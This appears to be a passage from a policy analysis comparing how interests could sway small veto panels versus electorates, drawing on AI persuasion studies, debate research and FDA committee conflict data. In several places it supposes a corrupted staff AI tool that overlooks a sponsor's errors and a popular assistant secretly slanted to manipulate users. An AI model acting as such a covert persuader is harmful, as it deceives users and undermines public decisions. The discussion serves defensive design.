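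These effects could matter a great deal to a small panel. AI won over 48% of the people who began by opposing a policy, while the groups of human persuaders won over 24% to 34%. If three refusals are enough to block a proposal, a randomly drawn panel of 12 has about a 75% chance of blocking one that 30% of the public dislikes. If every member had one of these conversations with the sponsor's persuader and responded as the participants did, that chance would fall to about 43% with the most persuasive group of humans and about 28% with AI.

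That calculation assumes that nobody answers the persuader. The participants were mostly strangers paid to hold one conversation alone, and they did not have to justify their opinions to anyone. A member has a duty to judge the case, hears both sides and must give her reasons to colleagues who ask. She would also know more about the subject, but this might not protect her much, because AI's lead over human persuaders was still 5.4 points among better-informed participants, compared with 7.0 among the less informed.

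Opinions may also be a poor guide to votes. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on whether AI could persuade nearly 15,000 British adults to sign real petitions and donate to the organisations behind them. AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

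The correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures was close to zero in both experiments. That is weak evidence on its own, because the second experiment compared only eight strategies, so only a correlation above about 0.7 would have been statistically significant. A direct comparison of the strategies is stronger evidence, since giving people information about the issue worked best for changing opinions and worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

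A member's vote partly resembles both outcomes. An opponent of the proposal may need persuading, while a quiet sympathiser may only need a push to speak up and vote as she already wishes. But signing a petition takes very little effort, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results may not apply when more is at stake. They also doubt that many people would give a persuasive chatbot their attention without being paid.

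Public dislike of such chatbots could limit their use. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a description of a campaign's approach. The descriptions varied in whether a human or a chatbot would make contact, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people judged the chatbot worse on five of the six measures, including acceptability and trust in the organisation behind it, but not on willingness to take part. Nobody in the study spoke to a chatbot, and an interest that hides its use of AI would avoid the dislike.

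### No AI, AI for the staff, or AI on both sides

The simplest response is to exclude AI from the members' work. This keeps their judgement independent and lets the designer make use of the finding about speed. If members hear only human advocates in person, and written submissions have a length limit, an outside interest cannot overwhelm them with the volume of material AI can produce. The interest can still use AI to coach its advocates, but coaching did little for the elite debaters. An advocate who receives AI suggestions during the hearing might do better, so the body should keep phones and earpieces out of the room.

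The exclusion of AI from the body will never be complete, because witnesses draft their evidence with AI and members who live at home can consult a chatbot on their phones. Exclusion also deprives members of AI's help with long files.

A middle course is to let the staff use AI for narrow checks and keep it away from the members. Staff could use it to look up every reference in a submission, compare a summary with the original document and find letters that share a source. They can easily confirm what it reports, for example by searching for a cited article themselves. Looking up the references would have caught the false ones in the Stanford and Deloitte cases.

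Checking who wrote a letter is much harder. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that programs for detecting AI text wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native speakers. A body that discarded flagged letters would throw out letters from many immigrants but few lobbyists.

Whether the sender consented matters more than who wrote the letter. A letter that AI polished for a resident is genuine if it says what she means, but one that a consultant wrote and sent in her name without asking is not. Staff can ask her, but the air district's response rate was about 3%, so they would need to contact some 3,400 people to hear from 100. It is easier to verify people when they submit their comments, and the district is considering this, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Any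 extra step may discourage some real residents from writing, however.

An outside interest could try to corrupt the staff's AI tool so that it overlooks one sponsor's errors. The body could use two tools and test them with planted mistakes. If each tool independently misses 10% of false references, together they miss only 1%. But two products built on the same model might both miss nearly the same 10%.

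A more ambitious policy would give the members AI advocates. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that the judge could reach the truth on questions she could not investigate herself.

Experiments usually test debate with a story that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short exchanges of human-written arguments did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Longer debates with verified quotations worked better. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters, and judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads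 to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, which are closer to public decisions. People who heard two opposing AI systems judged the claims about 10% more accurately than people who heard one. The benefit was larger for those who began with mainstream views than for sceptics.

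The researchers already knew the answers to all of these questions. But there is no known correct answer to whether a merger should be approved, and the advocates could cite evidence that the members cannot check. AI advocates may also share blind spots, as rival human advocates can, especially if one company built both.

### When an adviser is worth the risk

If all the members rely on one AI adviser, an outside interest that controls it can influence every vote at once. Whether the adviser's help justifies that risk depends largely on how well the members would do without it.

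Suppose that a panel of 12 must stop a harmful proposal, three refusals are enough, and each member independently has a 60% chance of spotting the harm. The panel stops the proposal 99.7% of the time. An adviser raises each member's chance to 80% if it is honest, but there is a 2% risk that an outside interest controls it and uses it to lower each member's chance to 10%. With the adviser, the panel stops the proposal only 98.2% of the time. Failure is about six times as likely as before, because the panel was already so reliable that honest advice could add little.

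Now suppose the harm is so technical that each member has only a 10% chance of spotting it alone. The panel then stops the proposal about 11% of the time. If an honest adviser raises each member's chance to 30%, the panel stops it about 73% of the time, even with the same 2% risk, so the members should accept the help.

Nobody knows the real figures, and the evidence on how strongly people follow AI advice is mixed. Jakesch and colleagues, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), had roughly 1,500 people write on whether social media is good for society. A writing assistant that favoured one answer changed what people wrote and what they later said they believed.

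A trial with a real judge found much less influence. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly supplied or withheld a computer-generated risk score when the judge decided whether to release people after arrest. Imai and colleagues (2023) reported that the score had little overall effect. However, a score is much less persuasive than a conversation, and an experienced judge has her own habits.

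For most veto bodies, the best starting point is to let staff use AI for checks that a person can confirm, and to keep it out of the members' deliberations. A body with highly technical cases could add AI advocates for specific factual disputes, such as whether a dam would survive an earthquake. Members could record a provisional vote before hearing the advocates, so that anyone reviewing the case could see how many votes changed afterwards and in which direction.

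The case for excluding AI is strongest for a body that has to check conclusions people reached with AI help. Even then, its staff could use AI to check quotations and references. If the members cannot understand a proposal without an AI adviser, they may have to refuse it until someone can explain it to them.

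## Comparing a small body with the general public as a target

A sponsor that wants to build a new airport might need approval from voters in a referendum or from a panel of citizens chosen by lot. It could use the same AI persuader in either case, but persuading a small panel is a very different task from persuading an electorate.

### A panel of 25 and an electorate of 10 million

If 10 million people vote in the referendum and 48% of them support the airport, the sponsor needs 200,000 converts to bring support up to half. If a conversation with the persuader raises support by five percentage points, every 100 conversations gain five supporters, so the sponsor needs 4 million conversations. If only a third of the effect lasts until polling day, it needs 12 million conversations, which is more than the number of voters.

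Now suppose a panel of 25 people, drawn at random from the same public, decides by majority. Without persuasion, there is about a 42% chance that at least 13 of them support the airport. If the persuader talks to all 25, each member's chance of supporting it rises from 48% to 53%, and the chance of a majority rises to about 62%. The sponsor has held 25 conversations instead of millions, but still has about a 38% chance of losing.

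The table gives the chance that a majority supports the airport after the persuader has talked to every member, for different effects and panel sizes.

| Persuasion effect | Panel of 5 | Panel of 25 | Panel of 101 | Panel of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 42% | 34% | 10% |
| 5 points | 56% | 62% | 73% | 97% |
| 10 points | 65% | 79% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 20 points | 81% | 97% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

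In a panel of five, the chance selection of members affects the outcome more than a small persuasion effect does. Chance differences average out as the panel grows, so the same effect matters more. A panel of 1,001 would probably reject the airport without outside persuasion, but would almost certainly approve it after a conversation with each member, which a rich sponsor could easily arrange. A panel of that size is small enough for the sponsor to reach every member and large enough for small effects to add up reliably. Enlarging a body to make bribery harder may therefore make it easier to sway by argument.

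The referendum looks more predictable than the panel only because the example treats the 48% as known. If the sponsor's estimate of public support has a standard error of two points, four million conversations raise the sponsor's chance of winning from about 16% to 50%. To be 95% sure of winning, the sponsor would need about 10.6 million conversations, again more than there are voters. The same error barely changes the panel's odds, because the draw already makes its decision so uncertain.

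Many veto bodies can stop a proposal with fewer than half their members, and this can matter more than the size of the panel. Suppose that 75% of the public supports the airport and that eight refusals out of 25 are enough to stop it. An opponent who lowers each member's chance of supporting the airport by five percentage points raises the chance of a veto from about 27% to 49%. In a referendum, the same opponent would need 50 million conversations to convert the required 2.5 million people. The veto rule also makes it harder for a sponsor to win approval for a less popular airport. If public support is 48%, lobbying all 25 members with the same five-point effect raises the chance of approval only from about 1% to 4%.

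### When members talk to one another

These figures assume that members vote independently, but members who deliberate do not. Suppose that six members of the panel always follow one respected colleague, and that the panel decides by majority. The airport then has a 93% chance of approval if she supports it and a 3% chance if she opposes it, so a briber who could be sure of her support would hardly need to bribe anyone else.

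A persuader gains less from a dominant member's influence. Moving every member by five points now raises the chance of approval from 46% to only 55%, because seven votes depend on how one person happens to respond. A dominant member therefore makes a panel more vulnerable to bribes and threats, but less vulnerable to an argument that changes only a few minds.

Discussion can also undo persuasion. If the sponsor's case contains a serious error that each member has a 10% chance of noticing, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 25 members will notice it. That member can show the others before they vote. In a referendum, a million voters might notice the same error, but most of them would have no way to show it to the other nine million. The panel's advantage depends on the member speaking up and the others listening. It disappears if the error is so technical that nobody can recognise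 it without expert or AI help.

### Finding an audience

Most persuasion experiments pay people to listen, so they leave out the hardest part of persuading the public, which is getting their attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) studied both attention and persuasion in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first tested whether a chatbot could persuade Americans that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower university fees that states charge their own residents. Support was about 13 points higher immediately after the conversation, and about five points higher five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher was equally persuasive. In a second experiment, on three issues, a newer chatbot was no more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

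Chen and colleagues then advertised the chatbot on Meta's social networks. An advertisement that offered people $1 to talk to the chatbot reached 8,253 people, 73 of whom wrote more than one message. Each conversation cost about $2.64, including about five cents for the AI, so a cheaper model would save a campaign almost nothing. If the airport's sponsor showed this advertisement to all 10 million voters and got the same response, it would hold about 88,000 conversations and gain about 4,400 of the 200,000 converts it needs.

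Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot gains a vote for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for conventional advertising. The advertising figure assumes that only 1% of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in the real world, which was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked. The median answer was 14%, which would cut the cost of a vote to about $7. They also assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect outside the survey. Advertising may therefore be much cheaper.

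Even so, a sponsor with plenty of money could run out of voters to reach. An advertisement that kept 14% of a five-percentage-point effect would gain seven votes for every 1,000 viewers. The sponsor would need nearly 29 million viewers to gain 200,000 votes, unless repeat viewings changed more minds.

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues more generally that an ordinary message with a huge audience usually has more influence than a highly persuasive one with a typical audience. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies for winning petition signatures, each raised the share of people who signed by 16 to 24 percentage points,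 so the choice of strategy mattered much less than whether the conversation took place.

Evidence from real campaigns is even less encouraging for a persuader. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. They found effects in two rare circumstances. In the first, a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in identifying persuadable voters. In the second, a campaign contacted voters long before the election and measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded.

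Good targeting can make a large difference. In a summary of the same research, Kalla and Broockman report that the canvassing organisation Working America used early experiments to find persuadable voters. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls, experience and intuition. The five-point effect in the airport example is therefore optimistic for an average campaign, but possible for one that knows whom to approach. The experiments predate persuasive chatbots and concerned American elections in which most voters already had a party.

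A panel member is in some ways more like a paid participant in an experiment than like a voter, because she has to attend, listen and read what the parties submit. Inattention should therefore weaken a submission at a hearing less than it weakens an advertisement in the real world. If the panel must hear every submission, an outside interest can get its attention by making one, which is easier than getting the attention of voters.

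However, the body can decide how the interest uses that audience. It can hear the sponsor for an hour in public, with an opponent present, and forbid the private, adaptive conversations that gave AI its advantage in experiments. A government cannot easily impose such limits on an electorate, and most people would not want it to. The argument that small bodies are easier to reach is therefore strongest for a regulatory board whose members meet lobbyists every week, and weakest for a secluded jury.

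The public is also less protected than a small panel from an interest that already has an audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six AI chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. A company that secretly slanted the answers of a popular assistant would not need to advertise for conversations, because users would start them. It could not reach a panel that deliberated without AI, although members might have used the assistant for years before they joined.

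### Money and rival campaigns

In a referendum, an interest with enough money can reach nearly everyone. The Californian initiative that Bagg describes was Proposition 22. Companies including Uber and Lyft spent about $200 million supporting it in 2020, while opponents, mostly unions, spent about a tenth as much. It passed with almost 59% of the vote.

Ten years earlier, the Californian utility PG&E spent about $46 million on Proposition 16, which would have made it much harder for local governments to start or expand their own electricity services. The opposing campaign had only about $100,000, but the measure lost by about five points. These two results show that an enormous spending advantage does not guarantee victory. Nobody knows how either measure would have done without the money, so we can't tell how much it helped.

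An experiment can answer that question better. In *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* (2015), Rogers and Middleton studied a political committee that mailed its recommendations to voters in randomly chosen Oregon precincts in 2008. The mailing changed how people voted on ballot initiatives, and the results suggest that it defeated two measures that would otherwise have passed. Voters often have no party label to guide them on an initiative, which may explain why persuasion worked better in this experiment than in the general elections Kalla and Broockman studied.

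In a referendum, each side must pay to reach voters, so a rich sponsor may reach millions of people who never hear a reply. With a panel, the opponent needs only 25 conversations, just as the sponsor does. If the opponent takes back three of the sponsor's five points, the chance of approval in the airport example falls from 62% to 50%. A designer can cheaply give both sides equal time at a panel hearing, but doing the same for an electorate would mean funding a second national campaign.

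One side can still be more persuasive when both get equal time. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that campaigns or lobbying firms with the most capable AI could defeat rivals who have stronger cases. A rule that only human advocates may address the panel reduces this advantage, but in a referendum the side with the better AI could use it in every conversation with voters.

### Buying or misleading a whole electorate

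Three theoretical results show how two common arguments for leaving decisions to the public can fail. The arguments are that millions of people are too many to bribe, and that the mistakes in millions of independent judgements should cancel out.

*Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) studies two parties that take turns bidding for votes. It assumes that buying votes is legal and carries no stigma. In one example, two of the three voters prefer party X, by amounts worth 3.1 and 2.1 to them, and the third prefers party Y by 5.1. Winning is worth 2.2 to X and 4.2 to Y, and bids rise in whole units.

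Suppose the parties can only make campaign promises, which the winner must keep. Y starts by promising 3 to the voter who mildly prefers X. X replies with 1, Y raises its promise to 4, and X raises its own to 2. Y would now have to promise 5, which is more than winning is worth, so it gives up and X wins.

Now suppose the parties pay for votes in advance. Y offers 1 for each vote. X could bid more, but Y would then outbid it, and X would have to pay for a vote despite losing. X therefore never bids, and Y buys two votes for a total of 2, although most voters prefer X. In general, the party that values winning more buys a majority for almost nothing. In Groseclose and Snyder's model, a rival makes bribery more expensive because it can make the last offer. Here the stronger buyer can always respond with a higher offer, so the weaker one stays out.

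Dekel and colleagues assume that voters ignore the chance that their own vote will decide the result, which is reasonable in an electorate of millions. In a panel of 25 where each member is equally likely to vote either way, each vote is decisive about 16% of the time, so a member who cares about the result has more reason to refuse a small bribe. To overcome this reluctance, a buyer would need something like Dal Bó's payments for decisive votes.

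Where vote buying is illegal, the electorate has a much stronger defence. At $1 each, a majority of 10 million voters would cost about $5 million, which many interest groups could afford. But if each seller had even a one-in-a-million chance of going to the police, there would be a 99% chance of at least one report. The secret ballot also helps. Dekel and colleagues cite historical work claiming that vote buying was common and cheap in Britain and the United States before those countries adopted it.

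An interest can also mislead an electorate without paying voters. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the starting point for the theory, a majority of a large group is almost certain to be right if each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong. *Social Media and Democracy* (Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman, 2022) models a social media platform that reverses this result, even though voters know exactly how it manipulates them.

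In one of their examples, applied here to the airport, each voter has some information of her own that is right 55% of the time. If the airport would benefit the public, the platform tells everyone so. If it would do harm, the platform tells each voter the truth with 30% probability and otherwise says that the airport would be beneficial. A voter who reads that it would be harmful can be certain of it. A voter who reads that it would be beneficial should, by Bayes' rule, think this at least 54% likely, so she votes for it.

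If the airport is harmful, one person deciding alone therefore has a 30% chance of rejecting it. In a large electorate, about 70% of voters receive the false message and vote in favour, so there is almost no chance that the majority rejects it.

A panel of 25 that relied on the same platform and decided by majority would reject the harmful airport only about 2% of the time. But if three refusals were enough to stop the airport, the panel would reject it 99% of the time, because at least three members would almost certainly have received the truth. Discussion would also help if a member could prove what she had been told. The platform could respond by sending everyone the same message, but it would then fail whenever that message was true.

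The model assumes that the platform has no competitors and that people vote for whichever option they think is better. Gradwohl and colleagues show that the platform cannot control the result if each voter's own information is right more than about 71% of the time. This threshold rises to 75% if the platform knows what each voter already believes and can adjust its messages to match. Members who have studied a question for weeks are more likely to be right that often than voters who have glanced at it.

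Manipulation of this kind can also be hard to recognise. When voters' own information is right between 67% and 71% of the time, the platform can succeed only by sending false messages against its preferred option more often than false messages for it. Because favourable messages are then rarer, voters take them more seriously, while the unfavourable ones are too weak to put off people who already lean towards approval. Someone who counted the misleading posts on each side would therefore suspect the option's opponents.

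*Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) models a large election in which each voter holds a little private information. Without a manipulator, these voters would normally choose as well as if they knew all the facts. A manipulator cannot change this with a public announcement or with private messages that are independent of one another, but with linked private messages it can bring about any result it wants, including the opposite of what informed voters would choose.

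The manipulator makes voters unsure how good everyone else's information is. It nearly always tells all voters the truth, but occasionally it sends almost everyone an empty message and tells the rest the opposite of the truth. A sophisticated voter knows that her vote matters only if the election is tied. If voters behave as the manipulator wants, a tie is much more likely when most people have received empty messages, and in that case her own message is false. She therefore votes against her message. But in the usual case, everyone has received a true message and reasons the same way, so the electorate votes for the wrong option.

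The method can work with a small electorate. In one numerical example, Heese and Lauermann's manipulator gets the result it wants from 11 voters 93% of the time. In another, it almost always succeeds with 199 voters, even though 40% of them simply vote for what they believe.

This is better treated as a warning than as a forecast, for two reasons. Heese and Lauermann prove that the same messages can also lead to the correct result if voters expect one another to behave differently. Gradwohl and colleagues note that, in most studies of real elections, the large majority of voters do not reason strategically about ties.

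A small body can defend itself more easily than an electorate. Members who compare their messages and find that they all match will know the information is accurate. Heese and Lauermann accept that communication is easier in small committees, but point out that members who want different results may not be honest about what they know. The body can avoid relying on their honesty by giving every member the same file and banning private messages from the parties.

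### Discovery and time to correct a mistake

Private contact with a whole panel is risky because any member could report it. A public hearing avoids this risk, but it leaves a record of everything the sponsor told the members, so an opponent can check it.

A national advertising campaign is hard to hide, although its funders may be able to conceal their names. Four million private chatbot conversations could be much harder to examine. Each voter sees only her own, and the persuader can make different promises to different people. A journalist who sees a few conversations may not realise how the rest differ.

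The effect of persuasion can fade before either kind of vote. Suppose a third of the sponsor's five-point effect remains after five weeks. If the panel of 25 waits that long before voting, the chance of approval falls from 62% to 49%, close to the original 42%. But the delay gives anyone who knows the members' names five more weeks to bribe, threaten or speak to them again. A waiting period therefore works best when the body can protect its members throughout.

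Campaigns can avoid this loss in a referendum by concentrating their efforts in the last few days, when opponents have little time to reply. If the decision is reversible, voters who regret it may be able to hold another referendum or elect a government that will overturn it, while a panel that has disbanded can reconsider only if its rules allow someone to recall it.

### Pressing the body through the public

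An interest can also pressure the body by swaying the public. This may require far less than winning a referendum. The campaign aimed at the Southern California air board, for example, produced only about 20,000 emails. If AI were as effective as it was in the petition experiments, an interest could gain 20,000 extra signatures with roughly 100,000 to 156,000 conversations. At Chen and colleagues' price of $2.64 per conversation, this would cost between about $270,000 and $410,000.

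This estimate combines data from paid British participants with American advertising costs, so it is only a rough guide. It still shows why pressure can be cheaper than persuasion. The interest can mobilise people who already agree with it, so it doesn't need a majority or even many converts.

How members respond to a letter campaign depends on what they have to lose. An elected official who sits on a regulatory board may fear that 20,000 letter writers represent many more voters. A citizen chosen by lot has no election to lose, but she may still worry about angry neighbours. If the body ignores the number of letters and commissions a random survey, the interest behind the campaign has to change public opinion. Raising support by two percentage points in a country of 10 million voters would again mean persuading 200,000 of them.

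An interest that shifts public opinion also shifts the likely views of any panel then drawn from the public. In the airport example, raising public support from 48% to 53% before the draw would give a panel of 25 a 62% chance of approving the airport. The sponsor could get the same chance by talking to the members directly. A sensible sponsor would do that if it could reach them, but one that controlled a popular AI assistant might influence the public at little extra cost. Keeping the members' names secret, drawing them at the last minute, or excluding AI from their deliberations would not prevent this.

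### When each target is easier

An unprotected small body is the easier target for most interests. The sponsor in the example needs 160,000 times as many conversations for an even chance with the electorate as it needs to speak to every panel member. If it can also help appoint the members, offer them jobs or choose their experts, it no longer has to rely on the uncertain effect of argument. The advantage is greatest when the interest wants to stop a popular proposal and needs only a few refusals.

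The public may be the easier target when the body's members are unknown until the last moment, hear both sides in the same room and have no private contact with either. It is also a better target if the interest owns a platform or assistant that people already use, if opponents have no money, or if public opinion is very close to the voting threshold. A small local referendum may require reaching few people. With 20,000 voters and 48% support, 400 converts would bring support up to half. If conversations raised support by five percentage points among the people reached, that would take 8,000 conversations.

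By lowering the cost of persuasion, AI may increase the danger to the public more than the danger to a small body. A company could always afford to send skilled lobbyists to talk to 25 people, so cheap conversations add little to its power over a panel, though AI does give it a somewhat more persuasive advocate. It could never have afforded skilled human persuaders for 4 million voters. With AI, it can afford to persuade on that scale if it can find an audience.

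A body without AI help could still be at a disadvantage. A voter who hears a doubtful claim can ask her own assistant to check it, while a member may have to rely on her colleagues and the staff. If that difference doubled the sponsor's effect from five points to ten, the sponsor's chance of winning over the panel of 25 would rise from 62% to 79%. No experiment described here has compared how people with and without their own AI advisers respond to the same AI persuader, so the size of this disadvantage is unknown.

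## Checking whether a body has been captured, and what to do then

Suppose a quarry board grants a licence that most local residents oppose, and the residents claim that the quarry company has captured the board. Carpenter and Moss would ask the residents to give a defensible account of the public interest, show that the decision departs from it in the company's favour, and show that deliberate action by the company plausibly caused an appreciable part of the departure.

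The law might supply the first, for example by forbidding any quarry that would put more than a certain amount of dust in the air at the nearest school. The board's own file might supply the second, if it contains a forecast of twice that amount. For the third, the residents would need something like an email in which the company's lawyer sent the chair a lower forecast that the board then adopted. Without such evidence, the residents can't rule out that the board may simply have misread the figures.

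An account of the public interest has to be "defeasible", meaning that an opponent must be able to argue against it and show that it is wrong. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between the two usual accounts: what majorities of citizens repeatedly vote for, and the result of a cost-benefit analysis. A designer can avoid some of this dispute by writing down the criteria before the body meets. A body that judged humanity's moral conclusions would have no agreed criteria, so an auditor might be able to check only how it reached its decision.

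An unwelcome decision, or one that benefits an industry, is not enough to show that a body has been captured. Carpenter and Moss compare such evidence to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing bitterly with his son a few days earlier. The argument makes the son a suspect but would not convict him. In 1992, the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large American firms stopped pressing for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had complied with them. He presumed that they liked the cost the limits imposed on newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits might have survived through inertia, because American law is hard to change, or because the public supported them.

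Few cases would pass this test. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to American air routes, comes closest. As New Rambler Review points out, they admit that probably no case passes without controversy. They accept that the test will miss some real capture because they think false diagnoses are more common.

A designer who waited for proof of intent, as a scholar sensibly would, might let a bought approval take effect. She can instead require more evidence for more drastic remedies. A suspicious pattern should be enough to open the files, but overturning a decision should take much more. Suppose an audit catches 60% of captured decisions and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If one decision in 20 is captured, the audit will flag about 78 of every 1,000 decisions, and only 30 of those will be captured.

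### Financial ties on American drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether it should approve a new drug. These committees only advise and have no veto, but researchers can compare members' votes with their reported financial interests, which is rarely possible elsewhere.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers 1,379 members who cast 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Its logit model estimates how each kind of financial tie changes the odds that a member votes for the sponsor, the company whose drug is under review. The last column of the table converts the results into percentages, assuming that members without ties vote for the sponsor 60% of the time.

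| Member's ties | Odds of a vote for the sponsor, relative to no ties | Share of votes for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Sponsor only, on its advisory board | 4.97 | 88% |

The difference for members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors could easily be due to chance, but the other two differences are statistically significant. The Milbank Quarterly's press release for the study, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, also links owning a stake only in the sponsor, or giving paid talks only for it, to favourable votes. Members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

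A simple count of conflicts would have hidden this pattern, because it treats a consultant to six companies as more compromised than a consultant to one. But the study can't show that the ties changed anyone's vote. A company may invite a scientist onto its advisory board because she already believes in its approach, in which case she would have supported the drug anyway. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) points out that members with ties may also have more expertise, and it tries to estimate each member's skill separately from her bias.

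Other studies have found less evidence that conflicts of interest affect votes. The consumer group Public Citizen examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found only a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and voting, as Pink Sheet reported. It also calculated that excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. A study that the FDA commissioned in 2009 found no statistically significant relationship between conflicts and voting. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) covers research that also found little practical effect on committees' decisions.

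*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) shows that the link between members' conflicts and their votes depends on how conflicts are defined. Under the FDA's narrow measure, members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but under a broader measure they were significantly less likely to. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and judged the evidence on members' votes to be mixed.

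The link between financial ties and support for approval was much more consistent among members of the public who spoke at the meetings. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, the odds of favourable testimony were three to six times as high for speakers with financial ties as for others. Most speakers favour approval in any case. HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* reports a study in which 82% did, including 99% of patients and relatives with experience of the drug. An audit that looked only at committee members would miss a company that had paid for speakers to travel.

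The reassuring finding about outcomes also has a limitation, because excluding a conflicted member's vote after the meeting does not remove any influence her comments had on the other members. The FDA itself describes a member's contribution to the discussion as her main impact.

A body that meets once could not be audited this way. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 69% in the table, a researcher would need roughly 430 votes from members with ties and another 430 from members without ties, but a panel of 25 would supply only 25 votes in total.

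### Asking two panels the same question

A body that decides only one question needs some other comparison. The designer can draw two panels of 25 from the same population, have a separate team brief each one, and keep the panels apart. The designer can then compare the votes, which might be 15 in favor on one panel and six on the other.

That is 60% against 24%, a gap of 36 percentage points. Over both panels, 42% voted yes. If each member voted independently with that probability, the standard error of the gap, which measures how far it typically strays through luck, would be

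√(0.42 × 0.58 × (1/25 + 1/25)) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 points. The gap is about 2.6 standard errors, and luck alone would produce one this wide only once or twice in a hundred pairs of panels.

Deliberation breaks that independence, because one eloquent engineer can persuade ten colleagues on her panel and nobody on the other. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *m* is the size of the panel and ρ is the correlation between the votes of two members of the same panel. With a correlation of only 0.1, a panel of 25 gives about as much information as seven people voting alone, and the standard error rises to about 26 points. The gap is then only 1.4 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six.

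Honest committees disagree a great deal. In 2014, the organisers of NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gave 166 papers to two separate reviewing committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, and each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

A private vote after the briefing and before the discussion would help an auditor interpret the gap. If the panels stood at 14 and 13 before the discussion and 15 and 6 after it, the second panel shifted during its discussion, and the auditor should find out who led it. If they already stood at 15 and 7, the gap is more likely to come from the briefings or from chance in how members were selected. The drawback is that members may feel committed to their early vote.

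The test is also too weak to reliably detect modest interference. Suppose an outside interest raises support on one panel from 48% to 60%, or three extra votes. Even if members vote independently, the gap will reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only about one time in seven.

Comparing two panels cannot detect an influence that affects both equally. If every qualified expert has worked for the sponsor, two honest teams will write similar briefings. If members of both panels had used the same slanted AI assistant for years, it would bias both equally, and each panel might approve the proposal by 15 votes to 10. A panel from another country could reveal a purely local influence, but not one that had spread everywhere.

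Organisers have run assemblies in parallel for decades, although usually for other reasons. German "planning cells", which the sociologist Peter Dienel developed in the 1970s, put the same question to several groups of about 25 randomly chosen citizens. In 2009, World Wide Views on Global Warming did the same with about 4,000 people in 38 countries. Because every group in both designs works from the same information, comparing the groups can reveal a domineering member or a clumsy facilitator, but not a slanted briefing. To test for slant, an auditor has to commission two briefings and compare groups that received different ones.

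The second panel can also deter capture. If both panels vote and a lottery then decides which result counts, anyone who has captured only one panel has an even chance of having wasted their money, and the difference between the two results may raise suspicion.

### Registers, published briefings and exit interviews

A contact register is a public log in which members and staff record who approached them, when and about what. It can reveal lopsided access, but not bribes, since nobody would record one. If the staff met the sponsor 14 times and its opponents once, an auditor has a reason to read the briefing closely.

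In a public register of contacts, the staff's entries may matter more than the members'. In 2020, an FDA committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, using a briefing document that the FDA and Biogen had prepared together. CSPI (2024), a consumer advocacy group, describes a later congressional investigation which found that the two had collaborated closely for months before the meeting, and that the FDA had given Biogen the draft text of the agency's own review. A public register could have shown those contacts before the committee met. Despite the joint briefing, none of the 11 members who voted accepted Biogen's favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, but the FDA approved it in 2021.

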